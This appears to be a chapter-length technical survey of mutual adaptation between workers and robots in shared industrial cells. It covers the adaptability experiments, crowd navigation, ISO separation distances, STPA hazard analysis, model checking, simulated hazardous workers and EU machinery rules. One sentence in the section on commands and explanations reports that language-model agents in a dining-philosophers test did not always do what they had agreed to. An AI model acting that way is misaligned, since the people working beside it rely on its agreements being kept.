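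The formula also treats departures from the best action as random. A worker with a sore shoulder who always avoids the upper bin is quite predictable, but a robot with no information about the shoulder might just lower its estimate of b.

### Predictions that make themselves true

So far the worker's values have been fixed, but in a shared cell they depend on what the robot does. Suppose they both need a screw from the same bin. For the worker, reaching is worth 1 if the robot waits and −2 if it reaches too, and waiting is worth 0. Let b be 3.

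The worker reaches 95 per cent of the time if the robot waits, but waits more than 99 per cent of the time if the robot visibly starts to reach. If the programmer assumes that the worker will reach, and so programs the robot to wait, the worker will almost always reach. Programming the robot to reach, on the assumption that the worker will wait, almost always makes the same worker wait. Either assumption would therefore seem correct in a log of a thousand cycles, even though the two contradict each other.

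Prediction is circular when a worker and a robot adapt to each other, because the robot's move depends on its forecast of the worker, and the worker's move depends on what the robot does. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the robot estimates a parameter that describes how its own actions affect the person's, instead of forecasting the person's actions alone. It may choose an action partly to learn more about that parameter.

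### The robot that finds no way through

A designer could try to avoid the circle by having the robot predict how people would move if it were not there, and then look for a free path. Trautman and Krause showed that such a robot may find no safe path and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives two reasons why robots freeze in crowds. One is that uncertainty about where people will be grows with time. If the uncertainty in each person's position grows by 20 centimetres on either side every second, a forecast three seconds ahead blocks an extra 1.2 metres per person. A few people are enough to block an aisle on the robot's map, even if most of the floor will stay empty.

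The other reason applies even if the robot predicts every person's path exactly. Suppose a robot that delivers parts needs a gap of 1 metre. Two workers are walking towards it side by side, with 80 centimetres between them and no room to go around them. If both walk straight on, the robot can't pass. Each worker would probably step 10 centimetres aside, as they would for a colleague, but a robot that predicts their paths separately from its own motion doesn't account for this cooperation, and better sensors would not change that.

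The remedy is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) treats movement through a crowd as a joint decision that balances what each participant wants against avoiding collisions. For one robot and one person, the plausibility of a pair of paths includes, for each moment, the factor

1 − exp(−d² / 2γ)

where d is the distance between the two at that moment and γ sets how much room they need. If γ is 0.5 square metres, the factor is 0 when they would be in the same place, 0.63 at a distance of 1 metre and 0.98 at 2 metres. A pair of paths scores well only if each path suits the one who takes it and the two stay apart. The pair in which the workers step aside and the robot drives through can now win.

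In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017), the robot works out the most plausible combination of paths for itself and the people around it. It follows its own path until the next observation arrives and then recalculates, so it can correct its plan if a worker has not moved aside as expected.

This approach has limits. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) takes into account that someone who has already gone well out of their way is less able to move further. If the robot overestimates people's willingness to move, it becomes pushy instead of freezing. Its plan also gives each worker a part that the worker doesn't know about, and a worker carrying a tray may not even see the robot. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* bases its model on the movements of pedestrians, who are on their way somewhere, whereas a worker at a bench may have no reason to move.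 The function that stops the robot before it hits someone should therefore not depend on the joint forecast.

### Estimating how willing a person is to adapt

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which the main unknown is the worker's willingness to change plans. In their standard task, a worker and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, which gives its sensors a clear view, or so that the robot faces away from the door. If they try to turn it in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

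Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, describe the person by a single number, the adaptability α. This is the probability that the person switches to the robot's plan when the two follow different plans. The robot can't observe α, so it has to estimate it from the person's moves.

The program uses five possible values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five are equally likely at first, the chance that the person will switch is 50 per cent. Suppose the person has seen the robot's plan but keeps turning the other way. The program multiplies the weight of each value by 1 − α, the probability of this response, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. They become 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, and the chance of a switch at the next step falls to 25 per cent. After another refusal it falls to 17 per cent.

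The robot then must decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. Suppose the better way of carrying the table is worth 20 points and the other way 15, and each lost step reduces the reward by 10 per cent. If p is the chance that the person switches, one more attempt is worth 20p + 13.5(1 − p) on average, while following the person immediately is worth 15. Another attempt is therefore better if p is above about 23 per cent. In this simplified version, the robot tries again after the first refusal and follows the person after the second. The real program plans more steps ahead, but it makes the same trade-off between the better result and the time lost in disagreement.

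### What happened in the table experiment

The participants in this experiment worked online. They chose a direction by clicking a button, and a video showed the table turning if the robot had chosen the same one. The researchers started with the table slightly turned towards the worse position, to make that option look attractive, and left out people who preferred the robot's plan from the beginning. This left 69 participants in three groups:

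- In the fixed group, the robot always turned towards the better position, so people had to follow it to finish.
- In the mutual-adaptation group, the robot estimated α and acted on the estimate.
- In the cross-training group, the robot learned the person's preferred way by swapping roles with them.

With mutual adaptation, 57 per cent of participants changed to the better way, compared with 26 per cent after cross-training. These two groups had 46 members in total, and the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level. The purpose of cross-training is to learn what the person prefers, so the lower figure doesn't show that it failed. Participants rated the robot that estimated α as more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was only just significant, and the two groups were about equally satisfied.

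In an earlier pilot with 30 people, the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same time in 23 per cent of the samples, like two pedestrians who sidestep in the same direction. The pilot's model assumed that people react only to the last step. When a person tried the robot's plan for one step and then returned to their own, the robot had meanwhile switched to the person's plan. The person therefore appeared to be following the robot's last move, and the program wrongly classified them as adaptable. For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues extended the model's memory to three steps, which described people's behaviour better. The fault resembles the one at the two grinding machines, where each order also reacted to a situation that the others were just changing.

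### People learn that the robot will follow

The researchers expected people to become more cooperative as they came to trust the robot. To test this, they had 43 new participants do the table task four times, and reset the robot's estimate of α halfway through. The share who followed the robot's plan was 47 per cent in the first half and 53 per cent in the second, which was not a significant change. Participants who had not followed the plan in the first half trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13 per cent of them switched to it in the second half.

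They had also become more confident in their own way of doing the task, which had worked because the robot had followed it.

In another experiment, 58 people did the table task and then passed the robot in a hallway, where it moved to the side they wanted to use. Of those who had held out over the table, 79 per cent held out again. One reason participants gave was "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Of those who had followed the robot over the table, only half followed it in the hallway. Some of those who did not follow it again said that people should walk on the right. Behaviour in one task therefore predicted behaviour in the other only weakly, explaining about 12 per cent of the variation.

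A robot that follows the person after a few refusals rewards people for refusing, although no one programmed it to teach persistence. On a production line this could reinforce itself, with the worker learning to hold out, the robot lowering its estimate of α and following sooner, and the pair settling on the slower method. The researchers reset the estimate between tasks, so the experiments don't show whether this would happen. An engineer could prevent it by having the robot occasionally retry the better method, but workers might find that annoying.

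### Performance and trust with a real arm

Turning the table takes both partners, so a robot that does not adapt to the person delays its own progress. A joystick-controlled robot arm, however, could ignore the person's input. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for disagreement to the robot's calculation in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017).

The researchers asked 51 people to work with a real robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then defined the other one as better. In one group the arm always went for the better bottle, in another it followed the person, and in a third it estimated both the person's goal and α.

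In the third group, 9 of 16 people finished the last of three trials with the bottle they had not originally chosen. When the arm followed the person, 15 of 17 people kept their original choice in all three trials. People trusted the arm that estimated α significantly more than the arm that ignored them, and not significantly less than the arm that always followed them.

The participants faced a real robot arm, so this is stronger evidence than clicks on a video. But "better performance" meant only that the person switched to the bottle the researchers had picked. A factory would first have to check whether the robot's preferred method saves time or reduces errors.

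### Commands and explanations

A robot can also propose a plan in words. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) repeated the online table task with 151 participants. The program now also estimated how likely the person was to follow a spoken request, and used both estimates to decide whether to turn the table or speak.

| What the robot could do | Participants who changed to its plan |
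|---|---|
| Turn the table only | 60% |
| Also state that it thought it knew the best way | 79% |
| Also ask the person to turn the table in a particular direction | 100% |

The request worked significantly better than either alternative, and people trusted this robot as much as the silent one. The statement of confidence did not work significantly better than silence, and people may have trusted that robot less. Some participants didn't believe the statement. The researchers then tried a firmer version, without "I think", on another 52 people. 90 per cent changed, but the difference from 79 per cent was not significant, and participants still expressed doubt in their comments.

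Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with research on driving, where explanations such as a warning of an obstacle ahead improved performance. A driver can look for the obstacle, but the participants couldn't check whether the robot knew best. A robot in a cell should probably give a reason the worker can verify, such as that its camera can't see the door.

The perfect score for requests is also compatible with a true refusal rate of several per cent, because each group had only about 50 people. Participants only had to click to follow the robot, and a worker who has to put down a heavy part may well refuse more often.

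This negotiation was limited because the robot had fixed sentences and the participants could reply only by turning the table. A language model could let a worker make a counterproposal, such as "You take the left side, I'll finish this one first." That might remove much of the guesswork about α. But the robot would then have to do what it had agreed to, and the language-model agents in the dining philosophers test did not always do so. A conventional program would need to turn each agreement into a definite assignment, repeat it to the worker and make sure the robot's movements match it. Speech is also slow and hard to hear on a noisy line, so the worker and robot would still have to settle most small conflicts through motion and force.

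### Training by swapping roles

Partners can also settle their roles before the work starts. *Human-robot cross-training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) borrows a method from human teams, whose members learn each other's jobs by doing them. In the task, a person placed screws in three positions and a robot drilled them. Some people wanted to place all the screws first, and others wanted each one drilled before they placed the next.

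Each round of cross-training has two phases:

1. In the forward phase, the person places and the robot drills. The program records what the person does in each situation and updates its forecast of the person.
2. In the rotation phase, the person drills and the robot places. The program takes the person's drilling as a demonstration of what the robot should do, and raises the reward for those actions.

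The forecast combines an initial assumption with observed frequencies. Suppose the program starts with four imagined cycles, and the person placed the next screw immediately in two of them. If the person then does so three times in a row, the estimate rises from 50 per cent to 5 in 7, or 71 per cent. If the program started with 40 imagined cycles instead, with immediate placement in half of them, the same three observations would raise the estimate only to 53 per cent. The designer therefore has to decide how quickly a new worker's actions can change the forecast.

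The 36 participants trained with a virtual robot and then did the task with a real industrial one. The researchers deliberately gave the robot an initial plan that differed from the participant's preference. One group swapped roles, and the other kept theirs and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad.

| Measure | Swapped roles | Rated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's drilling plan matched the participant's preference | 96% | 75% |
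| Trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person waited | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot waited | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

The differences were all statistically significant. The times come from only 20 participants, the largest group that preferred the same method, because a person's method, such as placing all the screws first, necessarily affects how they move and wait. Cross-training reduced the person's waiting time by 29 per cent, according to Nikolaidis and Shah's own figures. They report the reduction as 41 per cent, which is how much longer the other group waited.

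In the group that rated actions, some people waited because they weren't sure what the robot would do next, and others because it had learned the wrong sequence. Some stood back while it was moving. Cross-training seems to have made the robot and the person more predictable to each other, which matters because a hesitant worker is harder for the robot to predict.

The experiment doesn't show that swapping roles made the difference. A demonstration contains much more information than a rating of good, neutral or bad, so the robot might have learned as well from a person who demonstrated the drilling but never saw the robot place screws. Swapping roles also took slightly longer, but interruptions prevented the researchers from measuring by how much.

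Eight of the 36 participants changed their preferred method during training. In the group that swapped roles, the program's uncertainty about a participant's next action was significantly higher for those who had changed method than for those who had not. A cell could use a sudden rise in this uncertainty as a sign that the worker has changed method, made a mistake or handed over to someone else.

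### From a short session to a shift

People in these experiments did the task only a few times, whereas a worker doing it once a minute would repeat it 480 times in an eight-hour shift. Some of the early confusion would probably disappear within the first hour, but habits such as holding out against the robot would have much longer to develop. Fatigue may also lower b towards the end of the shift. The table and joystick models assume that α is constant throughout the task, which is reasonable for a few minutes but much less so for a month.

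The participants also differed from production workers. They were recruited online or near a university, and had no output target, supervisor or colleagues waiting for the next part. A disagreement over a virtual table takes a few seconds, but a disagreement on a production line may delay the next station. The worker may give way to the robot just to avoid this delay, even when the worker's method is better.

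Ajaykumar and colleagues criticise research in this field for concentrating on one person and one robot at a table, often with fixed roles. A production line may have several workers and robots, and its crew may change at the end of each shift. A robot that has spent eight hours learning that one worker likes to go first may misjudge the next worker from the first cycle. Resetting its estimates at each handover avoids this but discards what it has learned about people who will be back the next day.

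Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest using their method for factory tasks with clear goals and a flexible sequence, such as assembling aircraft wing spars. That seems plausible, because the program needs a short list of possible plans and a reliable ranking of them. The method would be harder to apply where the worker improvises, or where the faster way of doing the task is worse for the worker's back.

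The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor basis for forecasts about a factory, but the mechanisms are more likely to carry over. Two partners who change plans at the same time can keep switching back and forth whatever they are carrying, and anyone who works with a robot that always gives way after two refusals can learn that it does.

A plant could test for such effects by varying the robot's behaviour. For a few weeks, the robot could wait at the shared bin on randomly chosen shifts and reach first on the others, always at a safe speed and distance. Engineers would record who goes first, how long each partner waits and how often both hesitate. Ordinary logs can't replace this trial because they show only how workers respond to the robot's existing rule.

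## Checking a shared robot cell for dangerous interactions

Safety rules for shared cells limit the robot's speed and force and set a minimum distance from people, so that the robot can stop in time even if a worker moves at the worst moment. The rules do not depend on forecasts of what the worker will do next, which are often wrong.

In a hypothetical assembly cell, a robot takes a pump from a tray, carries it to a handover point above a workbench and stops. Once the worker has gripped the pump, the robot opens its gripper, and the worker bolts the pump to a base. After a few hundred cycles, the worker knows the rhythm and starts reaching for the next pump before the robot has stopped.

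### The protective separation distance

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, deals with workspaces that people and robots share. It defines a protective separation distance, the smallest permitted gap between a person and a moving robot. If the gap gets any smaller, the safety system has to stop the robot. For constant speeds, the distance is

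S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the worker moves at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1.0. The safety system needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds to brake.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the system reacts and the robot brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
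| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | given | 0.15 |
| C | How far a hand or arm can intrude before the sensor detects it | given | 0.20 |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | given | 0.10 |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | sum | 1.19 |

More than half of the total distance comes from the person's movement. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the robot both keep moving during that time. The robot's speed matters mainly because a faster robot takes longer to brake. If it always brakes at the same rate, the total distance is 0.61 metres at 0.25 metres per second and 1.67 metres at 1.5 metres per second.

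The formula assumes that the person heads straight for the robot without stopping, regardless of their habits or willingness to adapt. It therefore applies equally to a hesitant beginner and to someone who has learned that the robot always gives way. But the assumed speed has to be high enough. A quick grab can be faster than 1.6 metres per second, and at 2.0 metres per second the formula would give a distance of 1.35 metres. A heavier pump may also lengthen the braking distance.

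A worker cannot take a pump from 1.19 metres away, so the cell needs other measures for the handover. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) lists protective stops and limits on collision force as alternatives to separation monitoring, and a cell can combine all three. The robot could travel at full speed while the worker is far away, move slowly with limited force over the last stretch, and then stand still under supervision until the worker has taken the pump.

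Suppose the programmer forgets the slow last stretch. The worker stands at the bench waiting for the pump, but the robot stops 1.19 metres short because the worker is too close. Each waits for the other, which is a deadlock. If the worker steps back, the robot starts again, but it stops when the worker steps forward to take the pump, so the deadlock has become a livelock. The sensor and the stop work correctly and nobody gets hurt, but the cell delivers no pumps. A frustrated worker may eventually look for a way to switch the sensor off.

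Adriaensen (2022) found that work on robot safety concentrates on containing kinetic energy and keeping people and robots apart. These priorities are sensible, but they do not reveal problems like this standstill. Standards also require a hazard analysis that includes mistakes by the worker. According to Huck and colleagues, engineers mostly base this analysis on experience, reasoning and simple tools such as checklists.

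### Unsafe commands from working parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), described in the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas, is a more systematic method based on a broader model of how accidents happen. Older methods of hazard analysis are designed to find accidents that start with a failed component. But many modern safety problems come from unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains in its analysis of a medical robot.

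For the handover cell, the analysis has four steps:

1. The engineers list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, a damaged pump or a stopped line. They then list the hazards that could lead to them, for instance a pump that nobody is holding.
2. They draw the control loops. The robot's controller sends commands to the arm and gripper and receives positions and forces in return. The worker also counts as a controller, because the worker pulls on the pump, presses the restart button and watches the robot.
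3. They take each command in turn and look for situations in which it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write a requirement that prevents it.

The third step produces a table like this for the command to open the gripper:

| Command to open the gripper | Situation | Possible result |
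|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The worker has a firm grip on the pump | The worker pulls in vain and the line stalls |
| Given | The worker has only touched the pump | The pump falls |
| Given too early | The arm is still moving | The pump swings into the worker's hand |
| Applied too briefly | The worker's fingers are still between the jaws | The gripper closes on them |

The situation in the second row could occur without any fault. Suppose the robot is programmed to open its gripper when a sensor detects an upward push on the pump, because a worker who takes hold of the pump also lifts it slightly. If a worker reaches in early and bumps the pump from below, the sensor measures the push correctly, the program opens the gripper as specified, and the pump falls. It would be safer for the gripper to open only when the arm is at rest and the worker has carried most of the pump's weight for, say,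 0.3 seconds.

Lesage's *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the University of York, applies STPA to a similar cell in which the worker hands a component to the robot. One unsafe command makes the robot grab the component before the worker has let go, and another makes the robot release the component before it is secure. In Lesage's analysis, the second could happen because the component is too heavy, slippery or the wrong shape, or because the robot's configuration includes no check that the component is secure. The analysis also covers management decisions, such as failing to notice that a new worker needs training. Lesage found several unsafe actions besides collisions, including one that only stalls the line.

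Lesage also reports weaknesses in STPA. The method has no test for whether the list of unsafe commands or causes is complete, and the list grows very quickly if engineers check every combination. They can divide a large cell into subsystems, but they may then miss the emergent behaviour they were looking for.

### A safety stop that hides another fault

*An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) examines a robot arm for heavy loads, mounted on a driverless base. The base has three modes: it drives itself between tasks, stands still while a worker guides the arm by hand to pick up objects, or follows the worker sideways along a concrete wall while the worker drills holes at regular intervals.

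The most interesting finding is that the safety stop can hide a fault. Suppose the base is in the wrong mode and also has a wrong position signal, so it starts to steer towards a person. The safety stop correctly halts it, but the robot now looks just as it does in the second mode, in which the base is supposed to stand still. The worker can't tell that anything is wrong until the stop is released and the base moves off in an unexpected direction.

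Adriaensen and colleagues recommend that the arm move freely in the second mode and lock in a safety stop, so that the two situations feel different. They also want any warning to appear at the handles, where the worker is. In the drilling mode, the worker stands with their back to the base, so the base could approach unnoticed if a fault allowed it to steer in all directions.

The handover cell has the same ambiguity. A robot that has stopped to offer a pump looks like one that has stopped because the worker came too close. The worker should reach in only in the first case, because in the second the robot may start again. A light on the gripper that shows when the pump is free to take would remove the doubt, provided it turns off when the robot stops for any other reason.

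The study analysed only the controller that steers the base. The variables listed for that controller allow 96 combinations, and a full analysis would have to consider each command in every combination. The published table has 33 rows, some of which cover several combinations. Adriaensen and colleagues acknowledge that understanding the emergent behaviour of the worker, arm and base together would require analysing several controllers. Checking every combination for each controller would require a model checker.

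### When two controllers hold the same part

During the handover, the worker and the robot both control the pump. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, argue that ordinary STPA needs more guidance for such cases. Their extension, STPA-Teaming, looks for unsafe combinations of commands from different controllers. With two controllers and a single action, holding the pump, there are four combinations:

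| Robot holds | Worker holds | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | If it lasts too long, because the line stalls |
| Yes | Yes | If the arm starts to move, because it pulls the worker along |
| No | Yes | If the pump is too heavy for one person |
| No | No | Whenever the pump is off the bench, because it falls |

The next step is to check the order in which actions start and end. If the robot lets go of the pump before the worker takes hold of it, the pump falls. If the worker takes hold first, the handover works, but the arm must not start moving back until the robot has let go.

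An experienced analyst might find all of this with ordinary STPA by including the worker's grip in the description of the situation. The extension makes analysts less likely to overlook a combination. But two controllers with two possible actions each already have 16 combinations of actions given or withheld, and three controllers with four actions each have 4,096. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm to manage this growth and automate part of the search.

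They also describe nine ways in which controllers work together, including sharing authority over an action, transferring it, and keeping a consistent view of the situation. In the handover cell, authority transfers after a safety stop. The robot stops by itself, the worker removes a jammed pump, and a supervisor at a screen can restart the cell. If the supervisor sees that the jam is cleared and presses restart while the worker is reaching in for a loose bolt, both have acted reasonably on what they knew. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) recommends specifying in advance who stabilises the system after a failure, who diagnoses the failure and who decides what happens next. In this cell, the simplest rule would be to let only the person next to the robot restart it.

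The evidence for STPA-Teaming comes from aerospace. Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, also from 2024, applied the method to an early design for laser links between aircraft and found flaws in coordination as well as failures of single components. Finding more causes is useful, but it does not show how many remain. An assembly cell has fewer controllers than a group of aircraft, so the combinations should be easier to manage, but its workers and robots touch the same objects, and timing errors of a fraction of a second matter.

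### Searching every state of a model

STPA relies on people to think of the dangerous situations. In model checking, a program searches for them once somebody has described the cell precisely enough.

A simple model of the handover cell has two variables, the robot's activity and the position of the worker's hand. The robot is fetching a pump, approaching the handover point or waiting there, and the hand is outside the workspace or inside it. Of the six possible states, one is dangerous, in which the robot is approaching while the hand is inside. If the worker reaches in only while the robot is waiting, and the robot leaves only after the hand is out, the cell passes through only four of these states and never reaches the dangerous one.

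If the model also includes a human error, so that the worker can reach in at any time, the model checker finds a path to the dangerous state in two moves. The robot starts its approach, and then the worker reaches in. The program prints this path so the engineer can see what went wrong.

The engineer then adds a sensor and a rule that the robot stops as soon as a hand enters. The checker no longer finds any path to the dangerous state, but it finds a new problem if the worker keeps the hand inside until the pump arrives. The robot cannot move until the hand leaves, so the pump never arrives and the model is stuck. This is the standstill from the separation example, and the checker can find it even if nobody suspected it.

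The proof of safety holds only if the stop takes effect at once. The real robot needs 0.4 seconds to react and brake, and in that time a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 64 centimetres. If the model includes a delay between the sensor and the stop, the dangerous state becomes reachable again. The model has no distances, so it can't distinguish a collision from a hand that is still a metre away.

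Tracking distances makes the model much larger. If a space of one cubic metre is divided into 1,000 cubes, each 10 centimetres wide, there are a million combinations of positions alone for the hand and the gripper. Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues encountered the same kind of growth when checking robot plans.

### Model checking with human errors

Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues developed SAFER-HRC, which Huck and colleagues describe as the main use of formal verification for industrial cells shared by people and robots. Engineers describe the cell in TRIO, a formal language for stating how events relate in time. For example, an engineer could state that the gripper opens only after the worker has held the pump for 0.3 seconds. A program called Zot then looks for a sequence of events that fits the description but violates a safety requirement.

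Askarpour and colleagues later added worker errors to the method, so the search is no longer limited to workers who follow instructions. In the handover cell, the early reach would be one of these errors. Engineers still have to decide which errors to include in the model. If it contains only one worker, for example, the search cannot find an accident in which a colleague leans in from the other side to help.

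*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) notes that Zot is a bounded checker, so it considers sequences only up to a fixed length. Even if it finds no hazard, a longer sequence could still end in an accident. The researchers have also connected the method to a three-dimensional simulator, but mainly to display the results. The analysis still relies on the formal model to find hazards, so it misses any effect the model omits, such as the force of a collision.

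*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) uses a closely related method but gives the simulator a larger role. Its formal model describes a cell in which a worker fetches parts for a robot. From this model, the researchers extracted all 22 sequences of human actions that lead to an unsafe state within ten events. In one, the worker starts the robot in a safety override mode, fetches a part and places it on the table while the robot is running. The robot does not stop because the override has disabled the safety stop.

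Every step in this sequence except the first is ordinary, so the danger is easy to miss when reviewing actions one at a time. Someone may have a good reason to use the override during maintenance, and the danger arises only if normal work starts before anyone restores normal mode.

The researchers then ran the 22 sequences in a more detailed simulation to find out how dangerous they were. Using both methods makes sense because the formal model covers all the sequences within its limits, and the simulator adds distances, speeds and forces. The model contains loops, so sequences can be arbitrarily long, but the ten-event limit means that a hazard needing eleven events would not be on the list.

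Engineers can also use a formal model to design the safety controller. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) represents a shared cell as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to different states with given probabilities. A program then selects the controller that keeps the work most productive while meeting the safety requirements. *YAP* (2020) describes software for this kind of design and gives the example of a worker who supplies parts to a robot and a welder. If the worker comes close to the weld spot during welding, the safety controller can display a warning or order a monitored stop. The design method guarantees that the controller meets the requirements in the model, but not necessarily in the real cell. If workers reach in early ten times as often as the model assumes, the controller may no longer be the best one and may even allow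 a higher probability of harm than the requirements permit.

### Simulated workers who make mistakes

Simulation can include the movements and collisions that formal models usually leave out, but there are too many possible human actions to simulate them all. Huck and colleagues therefore search for the dangerous ones.

In the example, a worker brings parts to a stationary robot, which processes them and loads them onto a driverless vehicle. The intended sequence has six steps: walk to the storage table, pick up a part, wait for the vehicle to pass, walk back, put the part down and wait. With four kinds of action, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible combinations of this length. A set of rules removes those that can't happen, such as putting down a part before picking one up, which leaves 266 sequences.

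Each of the 266 sequences can still be carried out in many ways. Huck and colleagues varied the walking speed and the two coordinates of the place where the worker puts the part. Even with five values for each of these three parameters, there would be 33,250 cases to simulate.

The program first simulates action sequences with normal speed and placement. It starts with those closest to the intended sequence, because a worker is more likely to make one mistake than four. The distance between two sequences is the smallest number of basic errors needed to turn one into the other. A basic error is inserting, omitting or replacing an action, or swapping two neighbouring actions.

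The program then takes the riskiest sequences and adjusts the speed and placement to make them riskier still. For this it needs a risk score r, which it calculates at each moment and whose highest value it keeps:

- r = 0 if the robot is slower than 250 millimetres per second
- r = exp(−d) if the robot is faster and is d metres away from the worker
- r = 1 + F / F_max if the robot is faster and touches the worker with force F, where F_max is the limit for that part of the body

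A fast robot half a metre away scores 0.61, and one 10 centimetres away scores 0.90. The researchers counted a sequence as hazardous if its score exceeded 1.7, which means a collision at more than 70 per cent of the force limit.

The program uses the near-miss score to identify which changes bring the worker closer to an accident. In the handover cell, it could vary how early the worker reaches in. If reaching in 0.2 seconds early leaves a gap of half a metre and 0.3 seconds early leaves 10 centimetres, the program should try an even earlier reach next. If it recorded only whether a collision occurred, both attempts would produce the same result and give no guidance on what to try next.

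Huck and colleagues deliberately built safety flaws into their simulated cell and compared three ways of searching for hazards. The figures are the average number found over ten tests.

| Search | 300 simulations | 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences and parameters chosen at random | 17.2 | 26.7 |
| Riskiest sequences first | 16.9 | 34.0 |
| Sequences drawn at random, with riskier ones more likely | 11.9 | 23.7 |

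With 500 simulations, the program could try all 266 sequences once and still had 234 simulations left to make the riskiest ones worse. With 300, it tried only the 180 sequences closest to the intended one and found no more hazards than random search. But its hazards were closer to the intended sequence, with an average of 2.6 basic errors instead of 3.0, and therefore more likely to happen in practice. It was also more consistent, finding 14 to 19 hazards per test compared with 9 to 24 for random search.

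The best search still missed hazards. It found 38 in one test of 500 simulations and 30 in another, so it missed at least eight in the second. The total number of hazards is unknown because an exhaustive search would have taken too long. The flaws were also planted, so the experiment does not show how well the method finds flaws that engineers make by accident.

Huck and colleagues state that their method can find violations of a safety requirement but cannot guarantee that there are none. Their simulated worker was simple and could not, for instance, take an unexpected path across the cell. The risk score is also always zero for a slow robot, even if it presses a worker's hand against the bench, so an engineer would have to search for trapping separately.

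The worker in this simulation follows a fixed sequence and doesn't learn from the robot. If a worker would start reaching in early because the robot has always stopped in time, the engineer has to include that behaviour from the start. The method also assumes that the machines respond the same way each time. Huck and colleagues justify this on the grounds that industrial robots usually run fixed programs, but that reasoning doesn't cover a robot that adapts to its partner.

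### Rules for cells that learn

In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the finished application and its cell. Part 2 now includes the requirements for shared workspaces that were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. The new editions also use the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole task, and even a light, slow arm is dangerous if it holds a knife.

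Neither part is a standard for machine learning, so a robot that learns has to meet the same requirements as one with a fixed program. The company that builds the cell has to assess the risks of the whole application, and the safety functions have to keep the robot within its limits. This works well as long as learning changes only what the robot does inside those limits. Suppose the robot in the handover cell learns that a certain worker is quick, and raises its speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second to keep up. The separation distance should rise from 1.19 to 1.67 metres. If the sensor still triggers at 1.19 metres, the robot cannot stop in time. Either the learning software must be unable to change the speed limit, or the safety system has to recalculate the distance from the actual speed.

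In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but a correction changed it. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text for any later change.

The regulation refers to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operates with varying levels of autonomy. For a cell of this kind, it contains several specific requirements:

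- The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise later from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the manufacturer places it on the market.
- The control system must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.
- Software that provides a safety function must allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for one year.
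- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to the people who work with it in a way they can understand.

The rules are stricter if machine learning provides the safety function itself. Suppose the handover robot learns when to offer the pump, while a conventional laser scanner and a fixed program stop it if the worker comes too close. The learning then affects only the timing of the work. But if a camera and a self-evolving program estimate the worker's distance, and the robot stops based on that estimate, the program provides a safety function. An independent body then has to take part in the conformity assessment.

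The regulation is less clear about how to treat a program that the manufacturer trained beforehand and that no longer changes. The word "self-evolving" suggests that learning continues during use, but the regulation does not define the word precisely. A manufacturer using such a program in a safety function would be wise to settle the question with the independent body before building the cell.

None of the three methods easily meets the requirement to foresee how behaviour may evolve. Engineers can use STPA to list commands that would be unsafe no matter who or what gives them, and a fixed program can block those commands. Lesage notes that engineers have to refine the analysis of such a cell as the system changes, so they would need to revisit it when the robot starts using a command in new situations.

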